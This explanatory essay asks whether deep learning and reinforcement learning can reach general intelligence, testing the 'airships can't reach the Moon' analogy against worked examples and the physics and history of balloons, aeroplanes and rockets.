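# Whether deep learning and reinforcement learning can reach general intelligence, and what earlier technologies can tell us about it

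## The question and the terms it depends on

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a measured error. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained with both methods. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can produce general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Some doubters compare the methods to airships, which could not reach the Moon however much they were improved.

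The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) whether more network layers and more training data would bring real understanding, or whether "something more fundamental is missing". Five years later the models are far stronger and people still disagree, partly because they mean different things by general intelligence and because skeptics doubt different claims.

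### A network with two weights

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. For example, a network that predicts a taxi fare from the length of the ride might multiply the distance by a first weight, w₁, replace any negative result with zero, and then multiply by a second weight, w₂, to get the predicted fare. Replacing negatives with zero does nothing in this example, but larger networks need a step like this because without one, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

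Suppose w₁ starts at 1 and w₂ at 2, and the only known ride was 2 kilometres long and cost 7 euros. The network predicts 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 euros, which is 3 too low. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. Here it is the squared error, so it starts at 3² = 9.

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises the prediction by four times that amount, and the slope of the loss for w₁ is −24. For w₂ the slope is −12. Both slopes are negative, so both weights should go up. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ rises by 0.24 and w₂ by 0.12. The calculation then repeats with the new weights.

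| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Predicted fare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 5.26 | 3.04 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2.21 | 6.12 | 0.77 |

Real training does the same thing with billions of weights and enormous numbers of examples. Deep networks go back to the 1970s, and Mitchell attributes their rise around 2010 to data scraped from the Web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

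The taxi network also has a limit that training cannot remove, because the network can only multiply. If taxis charge 3 euros to start and 2 per kilometre, a 5-kilometre ride costs 13 euros, but a network that has learned the short ride perfectly will predict 17.50. Adding a third adjustable number for the starting charge fixes this, and gradient descent can learn that number too. Much of the argument about deep learning concerns failures whose cause is harder to see. More training might fix them, or an extra part might, or they might need a different way of learning altogether.

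### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning system learns by trying things, without being given correct answers like the fares somebody had to supply to the taxi network. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern field, gave an example in a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but the pupil has to find the muscle movements that pronounce the word by trying, because no one can hand them over.

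The state is what the learner can observe of its situation, an action is something it can do there, and the reward is the number it receives after acting. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard symbols s, a, r and π for these, and adds a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can turn left for a reward of 1 now, or turn right and receive nothing until a reward of 10 two steps later. With γ at 0.9, turning left is worth 1 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. A robot that considered only the immediate reward would turn left, even though turning right is worth more.

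In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs the probabilities of actions. After a batch of attempts, gradient descent raises the probability of the actions that led to better results than usual. So the two methods share most of their machinery but differ in where the training signal comes from.

### How developers make and use a 2026 model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, a stage they call pre-training. They feed it passages from an immense collection, and it gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is 1.39; if it was 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Nearly all such models use the transformer, a 2017 network design in which each token's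 processing draws on the other tokens in the passage.

Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning. In one form, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In another, the reward is verifiable, meaning that an automatic check, such as a software test, determines whether the model succeeded. In the terms of the robot example, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token or a request to use a tool, and the policy is the language model itself. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post, dates chatbots trained with human feedback to 2022 and models that reason at length before answering to 2024.

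When people use the model, its weights normally stay fixed. A program often called a harness lets the model search, run code and save notes, and adds the results to its prompt. The model can learn a task from that text, which is called in-context learning. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, accepts in the Sequoia interview that new context changes what a model does, but objects that the weights don't change. He mentions a partial exception: the coding company Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model, then updates the weights in a batch.

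Calling these systems next-word predictors therefore describes only the first part of their training, and some criticism applies only to that part. According to *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026), Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that language models have no goals because they lack a reward signal. This is a fair description of pre-training, but not of a model whose developer has repeatedly rewarded it for passing tests. The complaint about fixed weights is harder to answer.

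### What counts as general intelligence

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as the title of a book of papers in 2005. People later realised that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) contrasted AGI with narrow AI, which people must reprogram or reconfigure when the task changes even a little. No precise definition of AGI ever won general acceptance. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) find that the best-known definitions fall into three clusters, based on whether a system must do tasks or learn them and how wide a range of tasks counts.

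One group of definitions is based on breadth of performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard and tests ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that these domains come from a psychological theory of human cognition. The test excludes motor skills and specialised professional know-how. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a well-known scheme by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also grades systems on what they can do, regardless of how they do it, although it includes learning new skills among the things a general system must do.

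In 2019 François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests for AI, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking account of what the learner already knew and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. They would score the same on a test of performance, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent.

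The remaining definitions are about paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others require a system to perform most human professions at the level of a typical worker, or to do almost all the cognitive work that people can do remotely. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defence of these definitions, which is that society cares about AGI largely because of what it would do to work. The same paper also points out a drawback, which is that they mix what a system can do with the economics of deploying it. If a definition requires the machine to be cheaper than a worker, a system could stop counting as AGI because the price of electricity rose. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the term directly to a figure of 100 billion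 dollars.

These differences can change whether a system counts as generally intelligent. A model might do nearly every office job well because its developers trained it on huge amounts of data for each one, yet be hopeless at anything else. It might meet a definition based on paid cognitive work, but it would do badly on Chollet's. The opposite is true of a newborn child, who can't do any job or pass any exam but will learn a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a model needs.

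OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off a dispute of this sort in September 2026. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's tests, reported that the model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar environments, and 99% with a different harness (the software around the model). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made claims about the model being AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but said its ARC result was no proof of AGI, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. The score is strong evidence that a system can work out new environments, but much weaker evidence that the same system could hold down a job. The jump from 63% to 99% also shows how much a result can depend on the harness.

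### Three claims, and who holds them

"Deep learning will never get there" can mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it rules out as a route to general intelligence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim about scale | Larger versions of today's models, trained in the same way | A larger model of this kind that is generally intelligent |
| The claim about language models | Every system built around a large language model | Success by a language model with, for example, a new kind of memory |
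| The claim about the whole approach | Every system based on deep learning and reinforcement learning | Success by any such system, including one trained mainly on video |

Anyone who accepts the claim about the whole approach has to accept the other two. The reverse does not hold, though arguments often assume it does. For example, an experiment in which bigger models stop improving supports the claim about scale, but it provides little evidence about a language model with an added part, and even less about other kinds of neural networks.

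Almost every model now comes with tools, so "built around" a language model needs a test. Goertzel offered a usable one in 2023, which says that a system centres on a language model if the model supplies most of the system's intelligence and coordinates its other parts. Borderline cases were rare then but are now common. Goertzel thought that improving such systems step by step would not reach human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computing power, but that a language model could be an important component of a system that did.

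The Astral Codex Ten post frames the claims as a question about how far back one would have to go, past the transformer or past deep learning itself, to find the branch that leads to AGI. It concludes that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is weaker, because the brain shows that some network can be generally intelligent, not that gradient descent will find it. Mitchell warns that artificial networks are only loosely inspired by the brain.

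Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, rejects language models but not deep learning. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) relayed from The Korea Herald. He granted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but contrasted them with a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours. He proposes instead a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun is also one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and their paper recommends acquiring such knowledge through self-supervised learning, which is deep learning in the ordinary sense, with a network that typically learns by predicting hidden parts of its data.

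Marcus wants a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic methods, which represent facts and rules explicitly and operate on them step by step. GPT-6 Astra has made this position harder to classify. ARC Prize found that the model wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of the environments it was exploring. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". A defender of deep learning could also claim the result as support, if a trained network produced the symbols without a built-in symbolic component. Marcus notes that outsiders don't know much about how the system works, so neither side can yet show whether it has such a component.

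Sutton favours reinforcement learning from continuous experience, and wants to rebuild deep learning to make that possible. Announcing Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). He seems to be criticising current methods rather than the whole approach, since in the Sequoia interview he describes the aim as "continual deep learning", and one of the proposed algorithms is the standard training method with new random units added as it runs. In the same interview, he calls language models a big breakthrough that covers perhaps "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

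None of these three holds the strict form of the claim about the whole approach. LeCun and Sutton both expect to use neural networks that learn from data or experience, and Marcus expects to use them alongside something else. People who cite them as saying that deep learning is a dead end overstate their views.

None of these claims implies that present methods are of little use. Sutton said in Shanghai that current AI is already very useful and has created real economic value, and asked the audience to distinguish commercial success from progress in the science of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system can be extremely useful without being general. Chess programs that beat every human player have long shown that a narrow system can even be superhuman. Only the definitions based on paid work tie general intelligence to usefulness. They would count a system as generally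 intelligent if it became useful enough in enough occupations, however it had learned to do them.

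## The airship argument and the physics behind it

The airship comparison appeared in a post on an internet forum for Tesla owners. Its author was responding to a talk by Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, on six years of progress in AI. The author compared deep learning and reinforcement learning to balloons and airships, and general intelligence to the Moon. He or she imagined a world where airships were as common and advanced as aeroplanes and helicopters are in ours. People there could travel all over the Earth, and it wouldn't matter to them that airships don't work outside the atmosphere. In the same way, deep learning might bring self-driving cars and a new industrial revolution without leading to general intelligence. The equivalent of the rocket engines needed to reach the Moon might be mechanisms of thought that researchers discover by studying the brain.

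The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2020) offered a bolder version in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He described it as a more detailed form of the old story that ever longer ladders won't get anyone to the Moon. In his analogy, AI research since 1956 had put people in hot air balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and around 2010 deep learning supplied an engine light enough for powered flight. The AI of 2020 was like an aeroplane of 1910, dangerous but going to improve enormously and change war, trade and travel. But human-level intelligence was on the Moon, and Brooks thought that a hundred years of improving the existing architecture would not reach it. Getting there would take rockets, which share some technology with aeroplanes but "use a different set of principles, equations, and methodologies".

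The forum post's author argues that present methods are worth having even if they have a limit of this kind, while Brooks says outright that they have one.

### The argument in steps

With the airship as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some methods have a limit that no improvement within the method can remove. An airship, for example, cannot leave the atmosphere, however good its design.
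2. Deep learning and reinforcement learning have a limit of this kind.
3. General intelligence lies beyond that limit.
4. Therefore, no improvement within deep learning and reinforcement learning will produce general intelligence.

The facts about airships establish the first premise but don't support the second and third, which are about AI and need evidence from AI.

The scope of the conclusion is also unclear. The forum post is about the two methods in their present form, and Brooks writes of improving "our basic architecture". If someone trained a completely new kind of network by gradient descent and it turned out to be generally intelligent, Brooks could call it a rocket, and a defender of deep learning could call it a better aeroplane. Read strictly, the argument supports the claim about the whole approach, but it may have been meant only to support something closer to the claim about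 scale.

Two other inferences from the comparison are easier to defend. The first is that a limited method can still be valuable, which is true whether or not deep learning has a limit. Sutton, for example, has doubts about current methods but praises their usefulness. The second is that a valuable method can get in the way of a better one. In *The Myth Buster*, a Newsweek interview, Brooks compares the AI field to five-year-olds playing soccer, who all go to the ball.

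The other inference is that fast progress within a method is not necessarily progress towards a distant goal. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short online post, gives the example of someone who climbs Mount Everest as a start on a trip to the Moon. The climber gets almost 9 kilometres closer, out of roughly 384,000, but has done nothing that helps with the rest of the journey. One reply defended some apparent detours, arguing that when nobody can yet see the key parts of a problem, working on neighbouring problems may be the best way to find them.

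The airship argument shows only that progress in AI need not lead to general intelligence. A new altitude record for balloons is no evidence that they can reach the Moon, because people already know what stops a balloon. Nobody has established what would stop deep learning, or whether anything would. If a critic predicts that deep learning can't do a task and a trained network then does it, any limit must be further away than the critic thought. So progress in AI is some evidence about whether deep learning can reach general intelligence, especially progress on tasks that skeptics named in advance.

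### Why an airship cannot reach the Moon

Imagine a block of still air the size and shape of an airship. It neither rises nor sinks, so the air around it must be pushing it up with a force equal to its weight. If an airship takes its place, the surrounding air pushes just as hard as before. This is Archimedes' principle, and Hodanbosi (1996), in *Buoyancy*, derives it in the same way with a cube of aluminium in water. The gas inside the airship has weight too, so the mass that the airship can support, including its own structure, is

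(density of air − density of gas) × volume.

At the same temperature and pressure, the density of a gas is proportional to its molar mass. TU Delft's *Ballooning* lists 2.02 grams per mole for hydrogen and 28.97 for air, which makes hydrogen about 7% as dense as air. A cubic metre of air at sea level has a mass of 1.225 kilograms, according to PDAS's *Tables of the U.S. Standard Atmosphere, 1976*. The same volume of hydrogen has a mass of 0.085 kilograms, so it can lift the difference, about 1.14 kilograms.

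A better gas would hardly help. Even a weightless shell with nothing inside it would lift only 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, and hydrogen already provides 93% of that. That limit is the density of the surrounding air, which designers can't control.

| Height | Air density (kg per m³) | Lift from 1 m³ of hydrogen | Width of the smallest balloon that can lift its own skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 1.225 | 1.14 kg | 1.5 cm |
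| 20 km | 0.089 | 83 g | 20 cm |
| 50 km | 0.0010 | 0.96 g | 18 m |
| 100 km | 0.00000056 | 0.0005 g | 32 km |

The last column is for a round balloon that carries nothing and has a skin of plastic film 2.8 thousandths of a millimetre thick, and it treats the air around the balloon as uniform. Making a balloon bigger helps because doubling its width gives it four times as much skin but eight times as much lift. But air density falls to a tenth with every 16 kilometres of height, according to *Aiming for a Much Higher Sky* (2014), an article from Japan's space agency, JAXA. The smallest workable balloon therefore has to be about ten times as wide for every 16 kilometres of height.

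The film in this calculation is the thinnest that ISAS, a space science institute that is now part of JAXA, developed for its high-altitude balloons. In September 2013 a balloon made of it set the altitude record of 53.7 kilometres and stayed at that height for 12 minutes. JAXA gives its volume as 80,000 cubic metres, its mass as 36.7 kilograms and its payload as 4.5 kilograms. At that height, a balloon of this size displaces only about 53 kilograms of air, so the skin, payload and gas together can't have a mass greater than that if it is to stay up.

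The earlier records show how easy it is to mistake a stall for a limit. Until about 1940, balloon makers mostly used rubberised cloth, and their best result was 22 kilometres, in 1935. Then manufacturers began to produce polyethylene film, and by 1972 a NASA balloon had reached 51.8 kilometres. That record stood until 2002, when ISAS broke it with a balloon that had one twenty-fifth of the volume but a much thinner skin. ISAS's engineers concluded that the field had concentrated too much on making balloons bigger, because the type of plastic they needed had existed since the 1970s. Even so, four decades of work after 1972 added less than 2 kilometres. In 1940, someone could have used the density of the air, but not a graph of the records, to predict where balloons would stop.

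The argument for Brooks's aeroplane is slightly different, because a wing can make up for thin air by moving faster. Its lift is proportional to the density of the air times the square of the speed. At 100 kilometres, the air is about two million times thinner than at sea level, so an aeroplane would have to fly nearly 1,500 times as fast for the same lift. A light aircraft that can stay up at 30 metres per second near the ground would need to fly at about 44 kilometres per second. But anything travelling horizontally at about 8 kilometres per second at that height is in orbit and doesn't need wings.

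### How a rocket avoids the problem

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Rockets and Launch Vehicles* compares a rocket to a scientist who sits in a wagon and throws rocks out of the back. Each throw pushes the wagon forwards. A rocket does the same with hot gas, so it needs no air to push against, whereas an airship loses its lift as the air disappears. Rockets work better without air. According to L3Harris' *RS-25 Propulsion System* (2024), the main engine of the Space Shuttle produces 418,000 pounds of thrust at sea level and 512,300 in a vacuum, almost a quarter more.

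The difficulty with rockets is that they have to carry everything they throw. Suppose a rocket of mass M throws out a small mass m at speed v. To balance the momentum, the rocket's own speed rises by v × m/M. As the tanks empty, M shrinks, so each kilogram thrown adds a little more speed than the one before. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* adds up all these small gains with calculus, and the result is

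speed gained = v × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for the masses gives

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(speed needed ÷ v).

Reaching low orbit takes about 9.3 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and leaving orbit for the Moon takes another 3.2, for a total of 12.5. The Shuttle engine's exhaust leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second in a vacuum, so a rocket using that engine must weigh e^(12.5/4.4), or about 17, times as much at launch as it does after burning its propellant. Of every 17 tonnes on the launch pad, 16 are propellant, and the last tonne has to include the tanks, the engines and the cargo. Landing on the Moon takes about 2.7 kilometres per second more, which raises the ratio to about 32.

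These numbers are hard to meet. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel*, the astronaut Don Pettit writes that building a working spacecraft out of 15% of the launch mass is already at the edge of what engineers can do. One part in 17 is less than 6%, so engineers drop empty tanks and engines on the way up. This worked for the Saturn V, but it was extremely wasteful. The rocket had a mass of 3,050 tonnes at launch and sent 45 tonnes to the Moon, according to Hippke (2018), in *Spaceflight from Super-Earths Is Difficult*.

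### The quantity a critic has to name

An airship can't reach the Moon because every airship depends on the density of the air outside, and measurements show that this density falls almost to nothing on the way there. This argument holds regardless of anyone's record of failure. Someone who says that deep learning is an airship should likewise be able to say what deep learning needs that runs out before general intelligence, and why a better design couldn't do without it.

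It would be unfair to require critics of deep learning to also propose a method that would reach general intelligence. People had known since the seventeenth century, from carrying barometers up mountains, that air pressure falls with height. Long before anyone could design a rocket to reach the Moon, they could have worked out from this that balloons never would.

A critic can easily meet this demand for a very small network. The taxi network cannot learn a starting charge, and that limit is as firm as the airship's. But adding one adjustable number removes the limit, so a proof about one design doesn't automatically extend to the next.

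The comparison is weakest here. Airships by definition rely on buoyancy, so they all share the same weakness. Deep learning is a way of training networks, and it specifies almost nothing about how a trained network works inside. A limit on deep learning as a whole would have to apply even to networks that nobody has designed yet. For example, a critic might object that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. That is true of most of today's products, but to establish such a limit, the critic would also have to show that no network trained by these methods could keep learning after its release.

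### What Brooks admits

Brooks doesn't name such a quantity. In surveys of experts, he usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic person expects. "I started with the beliefs," he writes, and then found an analogy that fitted them. The beliefs may still be right, but the analogy only explains them and gives readers who don't already share them no new reason to do so.

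He also admits that nobody knows how far away the goal is. He compares this to not knowing the depth of a planet's gravity well, meaning how hard it is to escape from the planet. If the Earth were twice as wide and just as dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and Brooks thinks that today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. If it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough. He points out that two hundred years ago, no one could have made a convincing case for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon.

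Hippke's figures suggest that Brooks is too pessimistic about the planet twice as wide as Earth. Its mass would be eight times the Earth's, and Hippke calculates that chemical rockets can still escape from planets of up to about ten Earth masses, though at that limit an Apollo mission would need a rocket of about 400,000 tonnes. Pettit is less hopeful. An article on his calculation is titled *If Earth Were 50 Percent Larger, We Might Be Stuck Here*. Both start from the rocket equation, which gives the ratio of masses, but they still have to judge how large a rocket people could build.

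A limit like this is less strict than the airship's. Suppose a critic showed that each step up in some skill requires deep learning to use ten times as much data as the last. Deep learning would then be like a rocket on a heavy planet. The trip may take too much fuel to be practical, but someone can calculate the amount and might be able to supply it. Calling deep learning an airship implies that no amount of resources would be enough, and that claim needs much stronger evidence.

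Brooks makes the stronger claim anyway. He says we don't know what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, yet he is sure that "we are not going to fly there on winged aircraft". These statements conflict, because without knowing what human-level intelligence requires, he can't show that present methods lack it. People can rule out winged aircraft for the real Moon, even without knowing what technology would work, because they know where it is and that there is no air on the way.

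### The space in between

A reader who commented on Brooks's essay liked the comparison but thought it left out the intermediate stages. There is only empty space on the way to the Moon, but the commenter expected many systems with interesting uses between today's AI and human-level AI, including "fragments of minds" that would help people understand what a mind is. The commenter thought that ignoring these systems leads towards magical thinking, as if a mind had some vital force that researchers must capture all at once or not at all. The commenter suggested organic chemistry as a better comparison. People once believed that making the substances of living things required a vital force, and then chemists gradually learned to make more of them.

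Flight does have a gap between the highest balloons and the lowest satellites. JAXA notes that no vehicle can stay at those heights, because the air is too thin for balloons but still slows satellites down. If AI had a gap like that, progress would stop at some level of ability and resume only with a new kind of system. The commenter is right that nothing in Brooks's essay shows that such a gap exists in AI. But a series of useful systems doesn't guarantee that one method can produce them all. Chemists could make steady progress while changing their methods, and AI researchers might have to do the same.

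According to another comment on the essay, useful intermediate systems could encourage people either to keep building longer ladders or to build parts of the eventual rocket that are worth having on their own.

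## What early technologies passed on to later ones

Aeroplanes took engineers, materials and pilots from airships, but their wings came from elsewhere, and rockets are older than both. *Artificial Clouds and Inflammable Air*, a Distillations article on the first balloons, simplifies this history when it ends by saying that balloons eventually developed into aeroplanes and even spaceships. If that were right, someone could accept that deep learning is like the airship and still expect it to develop into whatever comes next.

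### A balloon with the wrong explanation

Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier, brothers from a French papermaking family, noticed that smoke rises and can carry scraps of paper with it. They first tried filling a paper bag with steam, which made it soggy, but a fire worked much better. On November 21, 1783, two men flew over Paris for 25 minutes in one of the brothers' balloons.

The Montgolfiers thought that thick smoke kept the balloon up, according to the American Physical Society (APS), so they burned straw, wool and old shoes to make plenty of it. They also seem to have believed they had produced an unknown light gas. Guinness World Records' *How did burning shoes and flying sheep lead to the first hot-air balloon?* recounts that they later added spoiled meat to the fire because it appeared to help. Other people made the same mistake and spoke of "Montgolfiers' gas" until 1785, when the physicist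 de Saussure proved that the balloons rose because heat thins the air inside them, according to Wonders of World Aviation. In Joseph's own later account, which Distillations retells, he was thinking about hot air from the start, so the brothers may have been less confused than their choice of fuel suggests.

The Parisian lecturer Jacques Charles made a different mistake. He assumed that the Montgolfiers had used hydrogen, because it was the only gas he knew to be lighter than air, and he set out to copy them. His hydrogen balloon flew in August 1783, and a larger one carried two men for two hours that December. His design was better because hydrogen lifts four times as much as the same volume of air heated to 100 °C. Air expands by 30% when heated from 15 °C to that temperature, according to the gas law that Charles worked out in 1787, so a cubic metre of the heated air can lift about 0.28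 kilograms.

The Montgolfiers built a working aircraft with the wrong theory of why it flew. They are a good counterexample to the argument people sometimes make that deep learning can't lead to general intelligence because nobody really understands why it works. But the Montgolfiers couldn't have used their theory to work out that a clean fire would do just as well, or to predict how high a balloon can go.

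### Engineers, metal and pilots

A balloon drifts with the wind, and steering it requires an engine light enough for it to lift. Smithsonian magazine's *Kings of the Air* describes how the American showman Thomas Baldwin found such an engine at the workshop of Glenn Curtiss, a young motorcycle manufacturer. In October 1904 Baldwin's airship flew over the world's fair in St. Louis. It had a rudder for turning, and the pilot raised or lowered the nose by moving backwards or forwards along the frame.

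Curtiss himself may have been the airship's most important contribution to the aeroplane. Baldwin's success made Curtiss a builder of aircraft engines, and in 1906 his motors attracted Alexander Graham Bell, who needed some for his own experiments. That autumn Curtiss went to Dayton as the mechanic for Baldwin's new airship. He hoped to sell motors to the Wright brothers, and met them when they came to watch. He first flew an airship in June 1907 and joined Bell's aeroplane group a few months later. By August 1908 the group had built and flown three aeroplanes.

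Other airship people also moved to aeroplanes. Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who had steered an airship round the Eiffel Tower, made a short hop in an aeroplane in Paris in 1906. Baldwin later designed an aeroplane, and his pilot, Roy Knabenshue, managed the Wrights' exhibition team. Their work helped aeroplanes spread, but it can't explain where aeroplanes came from, because the Wrights had flown in December 1903, ten months before Baldwin's airship appeared in St. Louis.

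Light metal structures also came to aeroplanes partly through airships. *Evolution of Light Alloys in Aeronautics* starts with a German airship of 1896 that had a body of aluminium sheets. Plain aluminium was too weak for most structures. The German metallurgist Alfred Wilm then found that adding a few per cent of copper and a little manganese and magnesium, followed by heat treatment, gave an alloy comparable to steel at a third of the weight. This alloy, Duralumin, became the main material of Zeppelin frames. Claude Dornier and Adolf Rohrbach both worked on Zeppelins before they designed aeroplanes.

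The British drew a less helpful lesson from their Duralumin airship, the Mayfly. After it broke during a trial, officials decided that the metal was unreliable and at first forbade its use in aircraft. They did not agree to equip the Royal Air Force with metal aeroplanes until the late 1920s.

### Where the wing came from

An airship doesn't need wings, so the people who built airships had little to teach anyone about them. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made repeated glider flights in the 1890s and published tables of the lift he had measured on curved wings. He died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights used his tables in a formula that U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives as

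lift = lift coefficient × Smeaton's coefficient × wing area × speed².

The Wrights took the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, from Lilienthal. The other coefficient converts speed into air pressure. The engineer John Smeaton had worked it out in the eighteenth century for designing windmills, and people had accepted his value of 0.005 for almost 150 years.

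In 1901 the Wrights built the largest glider anyone had flown. It produced only a third of the lift they had calculated, according to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*. To find out why, they laid a bicycle wheel on its side and attached a small flat plate, which faced the wind, and a small curved model wing. According to Lilienthal's lift table, the lift on the wing should have balanced the push of the wind on the plate. They mounted the wheel on the front of a bicycle and rode as fast as they could. The wheel turned, so something was wrong, but the device was too crude to show what.

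The Wright brothers then built a wind tunnel. They tried about 200 wing shapes in it, then ran formal tests on 38 of them, each at 45 angles. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* describes their surprise at finding that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct but Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. A better value for the coefficient was about 0.0033.

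This correction explains only part of the missing lift. Replacing 0.005 with 0.0033 reduces the predicted lift to about two thirds of the original figure, but the glider had managed only one third. The Wrights traced other losses to the inefficient wing curve they had copied from Lilienthal and to the proportions of their wings, which differed from those of the wings he had measured. They had inherited a basically correct formula with a wrong number in it, and had used a good table for the wrong kind of wing. In a 1903 letter in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The impact of the tunnel*, Wilbur Wright wrote that he liked to "sift all the truth out" before giving up an error.

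The Wrights also had to work out how to control an aeroplane. Unlike a wing, an airship tends to right itself if it tips over, because its load hangs beneath its gas. The pilot of their 1902 glider could twist the wings to stop it from rolling, move an elevator to raise or lower the nose, and use a rudder to keep the nose pointing along the turn. By the end of that year the brothers had made over a thousand glides.

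### The rocket is older than the balloon

Gunpowder rockets existed by 1400, almost four centuries before the Montgolfiers. A reader called Dionysus points this out in a comment included in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a 2021 blog post about whether people should worry about advanced AI.

Those early rockets already carried their own source of oxygen, which a Moon rocket needs and an aeroplane lacks. The petrol engine in an early aeroplane burned its fuel with oxygen from the air, so it would have stopped in space. Gunpowder can burn without air because it contains saltpetre, which supplies oxygen. Space rockets also carry a substance that supplies oxygen, called an oxidiser. Makers of fireworks had been using oxidisers for centuries, though carrying one was new to aviation.

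Rocket programmes also took materials and people from aviation. The Saturn V's tanks were made from aluminium-copper alloys, the same family as the aircraft alloy Duralumin, and NASA chose its first astronauts from military test pilots.

| Technology | What it inherited | What had to be new |
|---|---|---|
| Powered airship | The gas balloon and the motorcycle engine | Propulsion and steering in the air |
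| The Wrights' 1902 glider | Lilienthal's tables and an old lift formula | Reliable wing data and control of roll, pitch and yaw |
| Powered aeroplane | The glider and, later, metal frames and pilots from airships | A light enough engine and an efficient propeller |
| Space rocket | The gunpowder rocket, plus metals and pilots from aviation | Far more powerful engines and stages that drop away when empty |

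In 1905, an airship could carry a person over a city, while rockets were mostly used as fireworks or signals. Anyone who judged the two by what they could do at the time would have wrongly chosen the airship as the better way to reach the Moon. This offers some encouragement to researchers who favour a neglected alternative to deep learning, but also to defenders of deep learning, because deep networks were themselves neglected for decades before they became popular around 2010. The history does not help us tell which neglected methods deserve more work.

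### Newcomb's case against the aeroplane

Unlike Brooks, the astronomer Simon Newcomb named the quantity he thought would stop the technology he doubted, the aeroplane, but he was still wrong. His essay appeared in a magazine on October 22, 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight. It is also the last chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

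Newcomb argued that a flying machine's lift per unit of weight must fall as the machine gets bigger. A machine small enough to fit in a watch case might fly around a room carrying a button. Doubling its length, width and thickness would make it eight times as heavy but give its wings only four times the area. Each further doubling would halve the ratio of wing area to weight again. Newcomb concluded that the smallest possible machine would be the first to succeed, and he doubted that a machine of any size could carry a person.

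His geometry was correct, but lift depends on speed as well as area. The doubled machine needs eight times the lift and gets four times from its larger wings, so it can make up the rest by flying 41% faster. Newcomb knew this, since he wrote earlier in the essay that a fast enough wing could bear any weight. But at the same wing angle, drag grows in step with lift, and power is drag times speed, so the doubled machine needs about 11 times the power from an engine 8 times as heavy. Flight therefore depended mainly on how much power an engine could produce per kilogram. Newcomb considered only steam and electricity, while the Wrights used a light petrol engine.

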